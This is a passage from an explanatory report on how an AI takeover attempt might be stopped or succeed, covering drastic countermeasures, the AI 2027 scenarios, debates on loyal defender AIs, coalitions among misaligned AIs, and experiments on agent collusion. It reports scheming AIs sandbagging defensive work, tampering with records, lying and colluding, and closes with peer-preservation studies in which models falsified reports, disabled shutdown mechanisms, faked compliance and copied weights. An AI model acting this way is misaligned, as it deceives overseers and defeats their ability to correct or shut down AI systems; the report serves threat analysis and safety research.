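Finding most of an AI's copies might not be enough to stop a takeover attempt. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and investigators have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They would have only about a 0.004% chance of finding them all, and on average ten would remain. If those ten doubled every week, there would be 1,000 again in less than seven weeks. The surviving copies would still be far from taking over the world, though. And if investigators could repeat the search every week with the same success, the copies would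 soon be gone, because each search would remove far more than a week's growth could replace.

### RAND's last resorts

If ordinary methods failed, a government might consider methods that would do enormous damage. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that could in principle work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. The study assumes that the AI has spread or will probably spread around the world and that it threatens an imminent catastrophe. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre.

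One option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that creates high voltages in wires and could destroy the electronics connected to them. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could be enough to ruin small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce this to roughly 50 volts, and large data centres may be well shielded. Vermeer thinks nobody could know how much damage the pulse would do without setting one off.

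One warhead would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between explosions. The pulses could wreck power grids and communications that people needed to survive and to fight whatever was left of the AI. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and fire back. Vermeer argues that if the authorities knew which buildings the AI was in, they would do better to cut the power there.

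Another option is to shut down the internet, so that the AI couldn't spread further or coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

- The companies that run the internet's backbone could stop telling other networks how to reach them. Nearly all of them would have to do so at about the same time, and most are probably outside the United States.
- The 12 organisations that run the internet's central address directory could switch it off. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this more practical. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would go on working for about a day. The directory also exists mainly for the convenience of humans, and a capable AI might not need it.
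- People could physically disconnect the places where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,000 such exchanges and over 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain.

Any of these would also disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and the systems that run power and water supplies. A shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it from every infected computer and organise that work without the internet.

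The last option is software that fights the AI on the computers it has taken over. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the processing power the AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Either would need to be good at breaking into computers, and the digital vermin would have to keep changing themselves as the AI fought back. Vermeer worries that the restrictions needed to keep a hunter under human control might prevent it from winning. The hunter would have a large advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used.

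Vermeer thinks such software is more likely to work than the other two options, but calls it highly speculative. A government could also combine the options. It would deploy the software first, because the software would need the internet to reach the AI's copies, then shut down the internet, and use the pulse only if everything else failed.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't offer a reliable solution, but the study considers an especially hard case. It assumes the AI might be able to survive without human maintainers, whereas an AI that still depended on people to run the power grid would be easier to stop. It also assumes the United States acts alone and without much preparation. Vermeer thinks governments that had planned together could respond quickly in many places at once, with far less damage.

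### Whether a failed attempt makes the next one harder

If people stop one attempt, they may be better prepared for the next. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence of this, though none was a takeover attempt. The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to search its old records, where it found the Medicare breach. The attack also led Anthropic to search hundreds of millions of its own records, and it found no similar cases on Australian sites, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026).

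OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company has also started monitoring its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had allowed OpenAI to notify the New South Wales government of another improper access within 48 hours. The Medicare notification had come 83 days after the breach and 29 days after OpenAI recorded it. This is the company's own account of a single case, but it suggests that most of the delay was avoidable.

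Australia's government has accepted the recommendations of a review into the breach. It plans to make AI companies report such incidents promptly and to set up a regulator that can test models and punish companies. Companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Until the rules take effect, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose incidents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes. Other defenders can't learn from incidents that companies keep secret.

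Some lessons apply to more attempts than others. The minister responsible for the Medicare portal asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site, which would help only against an AI targeting that data. Faster reporting would help against almost any attempt. If a developer trained a model to stop doing the particular thing that exposed it, without changing the model's goals, the next attempt might be harder to notice.

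Meanwhile, AIs would keep improving. In the contest function used earlier, with m = 3, an AI with a strength of 50 has an 11% chance of beating humans with a strength of 100. Suppose it fails and people raise their strength to 150. If the next AI is no stronger than the last, its chance falls to 4%. If it is twice as strong, its chance rises to 23% despite the stronger defences. A failed attempt therefore lowers the next AI's chances only if defences improve proportionally faster than AIs do, or if the attempt frightens governments into stopping companies from building stronger models.

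## Defence by AI systems loyal to humans

People could improve their defences much faster if loyal AI systems did some of the work. Loyal AIs would also reduce an attacking AI's capability margin, because it would have to outwit them as well as people. If the attacker had a strength of 200 and the humans 100, loyal AIs that doubled the defenders' strength would cut the attacker's chance of winning from 89% to 50%, using the contest function with m = 3.

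Loyal AIs could also find an attack sooner. The 1,000 false alarms described earlier would take 25 people a week to check, but a thousand copies of an AI working at human speed could check them in an hour. Loyal AIs could prepare before an attack too, for example by repairing software and designing vaccines. But a schemer would do the same work until it was ready to act, and by then people might have put it in charge of the defences.

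### The race ending of AI 2027

In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, people make exactly this mistake. A leading American company called OpenBrain uses its AIs to build better AIs. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and secretly works against the company. Researchers find worrying signs, but a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own aims. (In an alternative ending, the company slows down.)

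Agent-5 doesn't need to escape. It gives excellent advice, and officials come to depend on it. It convinces the US armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both countries let AI run new factories, which make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, without realising that it will carry out a bargain the two misaligned AIs have made with each other.

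Consensus-1 cures most diseases and waits until it is very likely to win. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. But the takeover, in the sense used here, succeeds well before anyone falls ill. According to the scenario, people probably lost their last plausible chance of keeping control at the end of 2027.

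### Buterin's case for the defenders

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a critique of the AI 2027 scenario in July 2025. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and several other researchers joined the discussion.

Buterin doesn't dispute that a superintelligent AI could be dangerous. He objects to a scenario in which the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though medicine can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

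Buterin's most detailed example is disease. An infection spreads only if each infected person passes it to more than one other person on average. He guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut this number by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a general boost to the immune system by 1.5. Where nobody is immune, each person with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects about 15 others. The three measures together would cut that by a factor of 18, to about 0.8, and outbreaks would die out. Without the immune boost, the number would be 1.25 and measles would still spread.

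Equipment that reads the genes of unfamiliar viruses could also reveal a quiet infection before the attacker triggered it. Buterin acknowledges that these arguments don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", microbes made of mirror-image molecules that our immune systems might fail to recognise. He doesn't expect a clean victory for humans, but he thinks a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already has a powerful position. For example, an AI that values its present position at 90, victory at 100 and failure at 0 would attack only if it put its chance of success above 90%.

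Buterin is also optimistic about computer security. If only the attacker had a superintelligent bug finder, it would find many flaws, but if everyone has one, software developers can find the flaws before they release a program. He cites falling bug rates in carefully written code, though the figures come from an AI-generated survey. He admits he is more optimistic than most leading security experts. But the scenario has 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, Buterin says, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario claims.

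Buterin wants people to have AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them, to help them resist mass persuasion. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have a slightly less intelligent adviser on their side. A Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours is an early, much simpler example. Giving everyone such an adviser would take years, but Buterin thinks it may be enough to give one to the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

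### When the attacker builds the defences

The main reply is that nobody in the scenario has a loyal AI to build the wearable medical devices and air sensors. Kokotajlo imagines OpenBrain buying up its competitors, merging with them or driving them out of business. OpenBrain's own AIs would then build the defences, and would sabotage any devices that threatened their plans. An academic group might eventually make a loyal human-level AI, but he expects it to arrive too late.

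The AI researcher Abram Demski adds that even hundreds of competing companies might not solve the problem, because they would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. If each of five companies has an independent 20% chance of producing a loyal AI, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. That chance falls to 20% if the companies all succeed or fail together.

Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario depicts, and that careful preparation could defeat any particular weapon. He doubts this would be enough to win. France might protect its power grid from superintelligent hackers, for example, but it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. Buterin's defences could therefore save many lives without preventing a takeover.

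Buterin says his defences depend on who controls the weapons and the police. They would work only if local authorities aren't all controlled by the same AI, and if that AI can't hack them all or talk people out of defending themselves. As a precaution, governments could use several suppliers and choose locally developed or open-source technology. Kokotajlo expects the US government to reject such precautions in the scenario, because they would slow it down in the race with China and because it already believes OpenBrain's AIs are loyal.

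### Whether people would notice bad defensive work

A misaligned AI that does poor work on purpose risks being caught. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, suggests that OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts separately write their own list. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence of misalignment. OpenBrain could then train the AI to stop holding back, and might even remove the misalignment.

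Suppose the AI leaves out five vital projects, and the experts have a 20% chance of thinking of each one. They then have a 67% chance of thinking of at least one. But suppose they also propose 20 projects that an honest AI would have left out because it disagreed with the experts. If they think of one vital project, they would have to recognise it as the suspicious omission among 21, and the AI would have a plausible excuse for each.

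Kokotajlo's response is similar, and compares OpenBrain's staff to the public today. If OpenAI's leaders cared a lot about preventing a few people from gaining too much power, he says, they would put resources into better ways of governing the company and lobby to make them compulsory. The public doesn't treat their failure to do so as proof of bad intentions, because people disagree about what the company ought to do. OpenBrain's AIs could likewise do defensive research that looks impressive while neglecting the projects that would stop them.

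Lukas Finnveden, another participant, replied that pressure from the US government and most of civil society would have a substantial effect on OpenAI. He thinks OpenBrain's staff would have similar power over their AIs if they all took defence seriously. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company that distrusted Agent-5, but he was imagining leaders who trusted it and only a few worried employees. Davidson agreed that OpenBrain was unlikely to make the effort his test required. So the participants disagree more about whether staff would be suspicious enough to investigate the AI than about whether staff could catch it.

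Eli Lifland, who also worked on *AI 2027*, thinks being able to tell whether an AI is loyal may matter more than being able to build a loyal one. Scheming AIs would have to stop people from discovering a reliable test for loyalty, perhaps after finding one themselves. He thinks a superintelligence could probably do this, but that having to do it could significantly constrain an AI that was only somewhat superhuman.

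### What a lead of a few months is worth

Kokotajlo fears that a loyal AI would lose to a misaligned AI six months ahead of it, because the misaligned AI might find a strategy the loyal one hadn't thought of or sabotage its countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leading company. At least one of them would still need a loyal AI, though, and he expects the extra work of making an AI loyal to set a company back by more than three months.

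Davidson thinks a six-month lag is tolerable because large physical projects take years. If a misaligned AI needs three years to build a robot army, a loyal AI that can detect the build-up six months after it starts still has two and a half years to respond. But if the defenders also need three years to install their defences and start six months late, the attacker has six months in which to strike. Davidson's argument is strongest if the defenders can interrupt the attacker's construction, or if their equipment is quicker to install.

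How much a lag matters also depends on how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a lag of 3, 6 or 12 months equals a gap of 3.5, 7 or 14 points.

Nobody knows how to convert these points into strength in a conflict. For illustration, suppose that each side's skill doubles every six months, that the defenders have ten times the attacker's resources, and that m = 3 in the contest function. The last column of the table assumes that AI improves ten times as fast, so skill doubles about every 18 days.

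| Lag of the loyal AI | Gap at Epoch AI's rate | Attacker's chance if skill doubles every 6 months | Attacker's chance if skill doubles every 18 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 0.3% | 97% |
| 6 months | 7 points | 0.8% | over 99.9% |
| 12 months | 14 points | 6% | over 99.9% |

If progress is slow, the defenders' resources outweigh even a year's lag, but if it is fast, a three-month lag is enough to defeat them. *AI 2027* assumes even faster progress, with OpenBrain making a year's worth of improvements to its algorithms every week by September 2027. Kokotajlo and Davidson may disagree about a six-month lag partly because Kokotajlo pictures the two sides competing on skill, while Davidson pictures them competing to build things. An air filter designed by an AI from six months ago would probably still work well, but a six-month-old program for detecting intruders might be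 useless.

### How far apart AI systems are today

The gaps between today's leading models are fairly small. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months, so the four-month figure may partly reflect a recent jump by the closed models. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

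The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that a model typically keeps it for about seven weeks. Kokotajlo's condition that several companies stay within three months of the leader may already hold among released models. But companies could have much better models that they haven't released. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of an unreleased model, and OpenBrain does not release its best models.

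A four-month lag on general tests may also be a poor measure of how well an open model could defend anyone. The lag varies by skill, and was about seven months on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Defenders with an equally good model would still be at a disadvantage if they could afford to run only a few copies while the attacker filled a data centre with them. An open model might be misaligned, and attackers can download it as easily as defenders can. If open models keep up by learning from the outputs of closed ones, they could fall further behind once the leading company stopped releasing its best models.

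Even so, Buterin thinks that spreading the technology widely is safer than letting one company get far ahead, and Kokotajlo agrees that blanket hostility to open models is becoming riskier. Davidson thinks Buterin's view is also a reason not to merge all the leading companies into one project. If only one of them makes a loyal AI, the merged project might discard it.

### A loyal AI that starts behind

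A merger could also help a loyal AI catch up, as it does in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). This variation on *AI 2027* begins with three American companies within a month of one another in AI development. One of them, Elaris Labs, produces a loyal model, Elara-3, while OpenBrain's Agent-4 is misaligned and more capable.

The US government has the two AIs examine each other for a week. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already tampered with its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and orders its shutdown. The government then transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

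Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and later spreads to more than a dozen countries. By December 2027, it and a Chinese AI put their chance of taking over at only 10%. They expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon, so they negotiate for a share of outer space instead of attacking.

In AI Futures Project's story, Elara-3 has the advantage that its claims are true, and people who come to believe it can give it more computing power. But it has to obey laws and ask permission, while Agent-4 can lie, blackmail and help criminals. The president makes up for these handicaps by acting on uncertain evidence. Kokotajlo calls the sequence of events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he has seen similar ones in role-playing exercises.

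### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

AI Futures Project also thinks that Agent-4 and its ally would have succeeded given more time, by concentrating on the kinds of attack that were hardest to prevent. A loyal AI that is better at biology and persuasion may still lose if it can't protect the computers that run the power supply.

Attackers often need only one weakness. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, a loyal AI has a 95% chance of finding and repairing each one, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each flaw that remains. If all these chances are independent, the attacker has a 92% chance of getting in. The loyal AI would need a 99.9% chance of finding and repairing each flaw to bring this down to 5%.

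Buterin's argument is strongest when both sides find the same flaws. A defender who searches first with an equally good AI can then fix everything the attacker would have found. If the attacker's AI is six months ahead, it may recognise kinds of flaw that the defender's AI can't. Mathematical proofs that a program behaves correctly could reduce this advantage, because a valid proof holds however clever the attacker is. But a proof covers only what its writers thought to specify, and Buterin accepts that some flaws will remain because human intentions are hard to describe precisely.

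Recent cybersecurity tests show AI systems succeeding at both defence and attack. In August 2025, at the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. In 2026, AI models broke into AISI's most heavily protected simulated network, though it had no human or AI security team to respond. These tests measured defence and attack separately, so they don't show which of the two gains more when a loyal AI and a hostile one face each other.

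Defenders might also replace old, insecure programs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test in which AI models rebuild real programs from scratch, sometimes over weeks. Some of the programs are tens of thousands of lines long. The best model had scored 56% by July 2026. That is encouraging for a task of this size, but a rebuilt program can work correctly and still be insecure.

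Software patches also help only once people install them. Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, malicious software called WannaCry used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch. A loyal AI could write patches in minutes and still have to wait for hospitals and power companies to test them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people will build defences early enough. He asks why nobody built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions before such cases appeared. He adds that even after Covid-19, governments didn't shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defences. These examples concern human priorities, which a loyal AI might change by making preparation cheaper or arguing for it persuasively.

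Buterin would rather make the world harder to attack than rely on a powerful authority to hunt down every threat, because a hostile AI could take over that authority's surveillance and weapons. Kokotajlo agrees that protection is better where it is possible, but points out that we deal with murder by catching murderers, since we can't give everyone body armour. He thinks the most powerful AIs have to be loyal, whatever the weaker ones are like.

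The advantage can shift from the attacker to the defenders after a break-in, because the attacker then has to avoid detection at every step. Suppose an intrusion takes 32 steps, as in one of AISI's simulated networks, and each step independently has a 2% chance of alerting the defenders. The attacker has a 52% chance of finishing unnoticed. If a loyal AI watching the network raises the risk to 10% per step, that chance falls to about 3%. The loyal AI would have to recognise the intrusion and have permission to respond before the attacker finished, but it wouldn't have to find every security flaw in advance.

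## Several AI systems with conflicting goals

Developers may fail to build a loyal AI in time. People would then have to hope that the disloyal ones obstruct one another, which can't happen if a single AI dominates. This is the main reason to think a multipolar world would be safer.

Suppose three AIs each have a strength of 60, humans have a strength of 100, and the contest function has m = 3. If one AI attacks and the other two stay out of it, the attacker has an 18% chance of winning. If the other two help the humans, its chance falls to 2%. If all three attack together, their chance is 85%, the same as for a single AI with a strength of 180. Splitting that strength among several AIs therefore makes humans safer only if the AIs don't all join forces.

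Rival AIs will tend to restrain one another if each prefers human rule to rule by another AI and can see an attack coming early enough to help stop it. They will tend to join forces if they can agree on how to divide the gains and expect one another to keep the agreement. They may fight if each fears that another is about to strike or become too strong. Such a war would harm people even if no AI targeted them, because the AIs would be fighting over power stations, factories and networks that people also need.

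### A balance of power

If many companies and governments have AI, perhaps none of them could bring down civilisation alone. In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky calls this a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI and new weapons. But he thinks the objection doesn't help if the AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate. "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans," he writes. In the example above, the totals are 180 against 100.

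Karnofsky assumes that the AIs are willing to coordinate. Lukas Finnveden gives a reason to expect this in the discussion of Buterin's critique, which Kokotajlo reposted. Finnveden thinks that if there are several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they will probably have both the motive and the ability to overthrow humanity together and divide what they take. They wouldn't need to share a goal, because an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants pencils could both prefer half the world's steel and timber to the small amount people would let them have.

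A long period of peace wouldn't show that the AIs were keeping each other in check, because they could be waiting for a chance to act together. Karnofsky compares them to people who avoid isolated attacks on their government, which would fail, until they see a chance to rise up together.

### An AI that sides with humans

Another participant in the discussion, GideonF, proposed a way to break up such an alliance. One AI could offer to help humans defeat the other two in exchange for, say, 80% of all future resources, much more than the third it would get from an equal split among the AIs.

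In the example, a joint attack has an 85% chance of success, so an equal split is worth about 0.28 to each AI (0.85 × ⅓). If one AI joins the humans instead, their combined strength is 160 against the other two AIs' 120, and they have a 70% chance of winning. An 80% share is then worth 0.56 to that AI (0.70 × 0.8), twice as much as its share from the joint attack.

But if the AI thinks the chance that the humans will deliver what they offered is below about 51%, it does better to attack with the others. The other two AIs could also make a better offer. If they fought on without it, they would have a 30% chance of winning, so they could give up as much as 65% of the gains from a joint attack and be no worse off. That offer is also worth about 0.56. The humans' offer is very slightly better, but if the AI sees even a 2% chance that they won't deliver, the other AIs' offer becomes the better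 one. An AI in this position would probably join whichever side it trusted more.

Humans could raise their offer to 95%, since the remaining 5% of all the resources in the universe would still be far more than people have now. Finnveden agreed that a joint takeover wasn't certain but doubted that humanity would credibly offer large fractions of the future.

Thane Ruthenis objected that the deal would be fake, because humans couldn't enforce it against a superintelligence. Once the other AIs were beaten, the remaining one would no longer need people and would turn on them. Humans could ask it for tools to verify or enforce its promise, but Ruthenis expects it to sabotage any tool it supplies. Even if it gave them a mathematical proof, it could exploit a bug in the software that checks the proof, or mislead people about what the proof shows.

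If Ruthenis is right, the AI has more reason to accept the deal, because it can expect to end up with everything instead of 80%. People would then have replaced a joint takeover with a takeover by one AI. In the example, they have a 15% chance of defeating all three AIs without a deal. With the deal, they have a 70% chance of being on the winning side, but they keep their share only if their ally is honest. The deal is therefore better than fighting all three only if they think their ally is more than 21% likely to keep its word.

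The objection is weaker for help that people can check at the time. If an AI revealed where a rival had hidden its servers, investigators could go and find them, even if the AI had selfish reasons for revealing the location. This wouldn't protect people from the informing AI later, but it might give them time to prepare.

### Why the AIs might trust one another

AIs that plan to betray humans also have reason to fear betrayal by one another. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the escaped Agent-4 and the Chinese model Deep-1 would each like to cooperate while that is useful and then seize power alone. They prevent betrayal by merging. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both models work together throughout the Chinese company's systems, so neither model ever becomes strong enough to win without the other.

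Their later settlement with the loyal AI, Elara-3, gives the Chinese AI 50% of outer space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 the last 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. This settlement is much harder to enforce, because any of the three might cheat if it suddenly became stronger. To reduce that risk, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for the first few months and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. Factories spend most of a year making chips that can run only Consensus-1, a new AI that the other three designed to enforce the agreement.

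AI Futures Project says the deal could also have collapsed into a world war, and that it chose the peaceful version largely because that was easier to model. Humans in the scenario also have the advantage of a loyal AI, Elara-3, which can understand and negotiate the terms for them. Many world leaders trust Consensus-1 without understanding what it is for, and it eventually betrays them.

### When fear of rivals forces an early attack

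titotal, who argued that buggy AIs could give people warning, has also argued that AIs with incompatible goals would end up in a "battle royale". An AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips can't let another turn it into pencils. Even two versions of the same product could be enemies. If a company changes its model so that it prefers red paperclips to blue ones, the old version gets nothing from the new version's victory. It has to act before the company replaces it.

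In titotal's simple model, an AI must first defeat humanity and then defeat every other AI. If P is its chance of defeating humanity and there are N equally strong AIs, its chance of ending up in control is

P/N

Waiting raises P, the AI's chance of defeating humanity, because the AI gains knowledge and resources, but it also raises N, the number of competing AIs. The AI's overall chance of success is P/N. Suppose P starts at 1% and doubles every year, while N starts at 1 and grows by half every year. The AI should wait six or seven years, until it is certain to defeat humanity. By then there will be about 15 AIs, and its chance of beating them all will be about 7%. If P instead grows by half every year and N doubles, the AI's overall chance falls from 1% to 0.75% after one year and keeps falling. In that case, the AI should attack at once, even though it will almost certainly fail.

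In this second case, it makes no difference whether P starts at 10% or 0.001%. A slowly improving AI has a strong reason to attack early because it can expect a better AI to be built. titotal thinks this case is more likely, since taking over the world is very hard and early AIs will be quite stupid, but admits that this is probably a minority view among people who work on AI safety. If titotal is right, people should see a series of attacks that are each very likely to fail. They might respond by improving their security, though one of the attacks could still succeed by luck.

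An AI could also try to change the number of competing AIs. titotal imagines one that provokes a rival into a limited attack, hoping that frightened governments will stop companies from building more AIs. Several AIs could also pool their knowledge and eliminate any that refused to join them, which titotal considers probably the worst case for humanity.

titotal doubts that such an alliance would last. In an example with two AIs, each has a 50% chance of final victory if both wait until they are strong enough to defeat humanity. If one betrays the other first, its chance rises to 51% and the victim's falls to 10%. If both attack, each has a 20% chance. Whatever the other does, attacking is better, so both attack and both end up worse off. But the temptation to betray a patient partner is only one percentage point in this example. If striking first gave 49% instead of 51%, two AIs that expected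 each other to wait would both do so. The result depends on a real advantage to striking first, which might exist in cyberattacks and not in other kinds of conflict.

titotal also considers what happens when one AI comes close to winning. The rest then have a strong reason to help humans stop it, and they do the same to the next one that gets close. They would also let people attack any single AI, but would resist a plan that threatened all of them, such as switching off the electricity grid.

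One reader replied that the AIs could divide the universe. If one wants red paperclips and another wants blue, they could agree on a split such as 70% red and 30% blue, depending on their relative strength. Others answered that two human superpowers can't sign a contract that guarantees world peace, and that AIs might also hide their strength or break their promises. Even a reliable agreement wouldn't remove all the pressure to hurry. If 15 AIs split everything equally, each gets a fifteenth, which is worth no more on average than a 1 in 15 chance of getting everything. An AI would still prefer to act before there were more rivals to share with.

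### When a stronger party holds back

A powerful AI may also restrain itself because it would lose by taking too much. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies economic models of bandits and autocrats to a superintelligence that does not care about humans. The superintelligence needs zinc to make paperclips, and it can either buy the zinc from the humans who own it or steal it.

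If humans can punish theft and the threat is believable, the AI buys the zinc instead of stealing it. Suppose a theft does people 10 units of harm and punishing it does them 4. They will punish the theft, so the AI doesn't steal. But if punishment means cutting the power to a data centre that also runs hospitals, it might do them 30 units of harm. They would then put up with the theft, and the AI knows this, so the threat doesn't deter it. Punishment also fails if the AI is strong enough to avoid it.

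Competition can help people when punishment is impossible. Suppose each of several AIs controls its own territory and people can move between them. An AI can steal everything now, worth S, and get only s in each later period because people leave. Or it can take a smaller amount, T, in every period and let them stay. If it values a gain one period later at a fraction δ of the same gain now, it takes the smaller amount when

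δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 20, the AI holds back if its patience, δ, is at least 0.75. This protection fails if the AI is less patient, if people can't leave, or if the AIs agree not to compete for them.

A single dominant AI might still hold back if it has a long-term stake in what people produce. The formula is the same, but s is now small because people who have lost everything have little reason to work. Thompson expects an AI to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan, and therefore to tax people instead of robbing them. Training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers recommend to make them less likely to seek power, could make a powerful AI more destructive.

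This argument depends on the AI gaining more by keeping people. If it could seize the mines and run them with its own machines, stealing might bring in 50 in every later period instead of 20. That is more than the 40 it would get from taxing people, so it would steal however patient it was. Thompson replies that people could still do the work where they lag least behind the AI, leaving it free for harder tasks. That may not save them if the land and energy that keep them alive are worth more to the AI than their work.

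In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI has only one chance to take anything. People can refuse to produce more than they need to survive, which leaves almost nothing to steal, so the AI may pay in advance for goods that don't exist yet. If leaving people alone is worth 50 to it and trading is worth 80, it will pay as long as it values the delayed goods at 62.5% or more of their immediate value. This arrangement fails if the AI is less patient, and might also fail if the AI could force people to work or if some of them produced a surplus anyway.

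Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if punishment, escape and the AI's patience all fail. But only punishment does much to prevent a takeover. With escape or patience, people may live tolerably while AIs decide what happens to them. Thompson even includes slavery here, since a patient AI might give its slaves healthcare and education to get more work out of them. Competition and a long-term stake are therefore better reasons to expect people to survive a takeover than to expect the takeover to fail.

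### Experiments on collusion

Researchers have begun to use existing models to study whether rival AIs would collude, and some of the best evidence comes from markets. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had competing AI agents set prices repeatedly. Similar agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level. This fell to 10% when some agents were more patient than others, and to 7% when some had better access to data.

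Adding more agents also broke up the collusion, as did mixing language models with agents that used a simpler learning method. But pairing a model that has 32 billion weights with one that has 14 billion made the collusion more stable, because the agents settled into the roles of leader and follower. If the same pattern held in a takeover, an alliance of AIs might survive a difference in strength but split if one of them couldn't wait as long as the others, for example because it was about to be replaced. However, overcharging customers is very different from overthrowing governments, and a business that stops colluding loses only some profit.

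*Sticky Collusion* (2026) suggests that removing one AI from a colluding group may not break up the group. Researchers rewarded agents for colluding, then stopped the reward and told them so, but the agents kept colluding. When the researchers replaced one agent in a pair, the remaining agent still colluded. If the reward was still available, collusion formed again around that agent, even when the newcomers were different models. Fully wiping the agents' memories ended the collusion, but a partial wipe often didn't.

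Agents that can collude may still decline to. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tests their willingness by offering twelve models secret tools in two competitive games. The offer comes in six wordings and makes clear that the tools are unfair to the other players, so a model that accepts can't have misunderstood.

Agents may also plan to collude but achieve nothing. *Colosseum* (2026) therefore compares researchers' instructions to agents with the effect of the agents' actions. Collusion is "unprompted" if it appears without instruction, and is only "on paper" if agents are told to collude but hardly change their behaviour. A takeover plot could fail in the second way if the AIs agreed on a plan but carried it out badly.

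Researchers have also studied whether AIs will protect one another from humans. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models from six companies. They told each model about its past dealings with another AI, then gave it a task that could lead to that AI's shutdown. All eight models protected the other AI at least sometimes without being asked to, by putting errors in their reports, disabling the shutdown mechanism, pretending to comply or copying the other AI's weights to another server. They protected cooperative AIs more often than uncooperative ones, at rates of up to 99%.

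*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed most of the trends but not their size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20. In a typical task, a model graded another AI's work knowing that a low score would lead to its shutdown. In the model's records, the other AI had a trustworthiness rating of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

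The replication team then replaced the other AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. They found no significant difference between protecting the AI and protecting the human in the four models they tested. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AIs. But a model that covers for its colleagues, human or AI, would still be poor at monitoring other AIs, and a scheming AI could try to earn that model's protection by being cooperative. The team didn't establish why the models behaved this way.

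### Whether different companies' models would act alike

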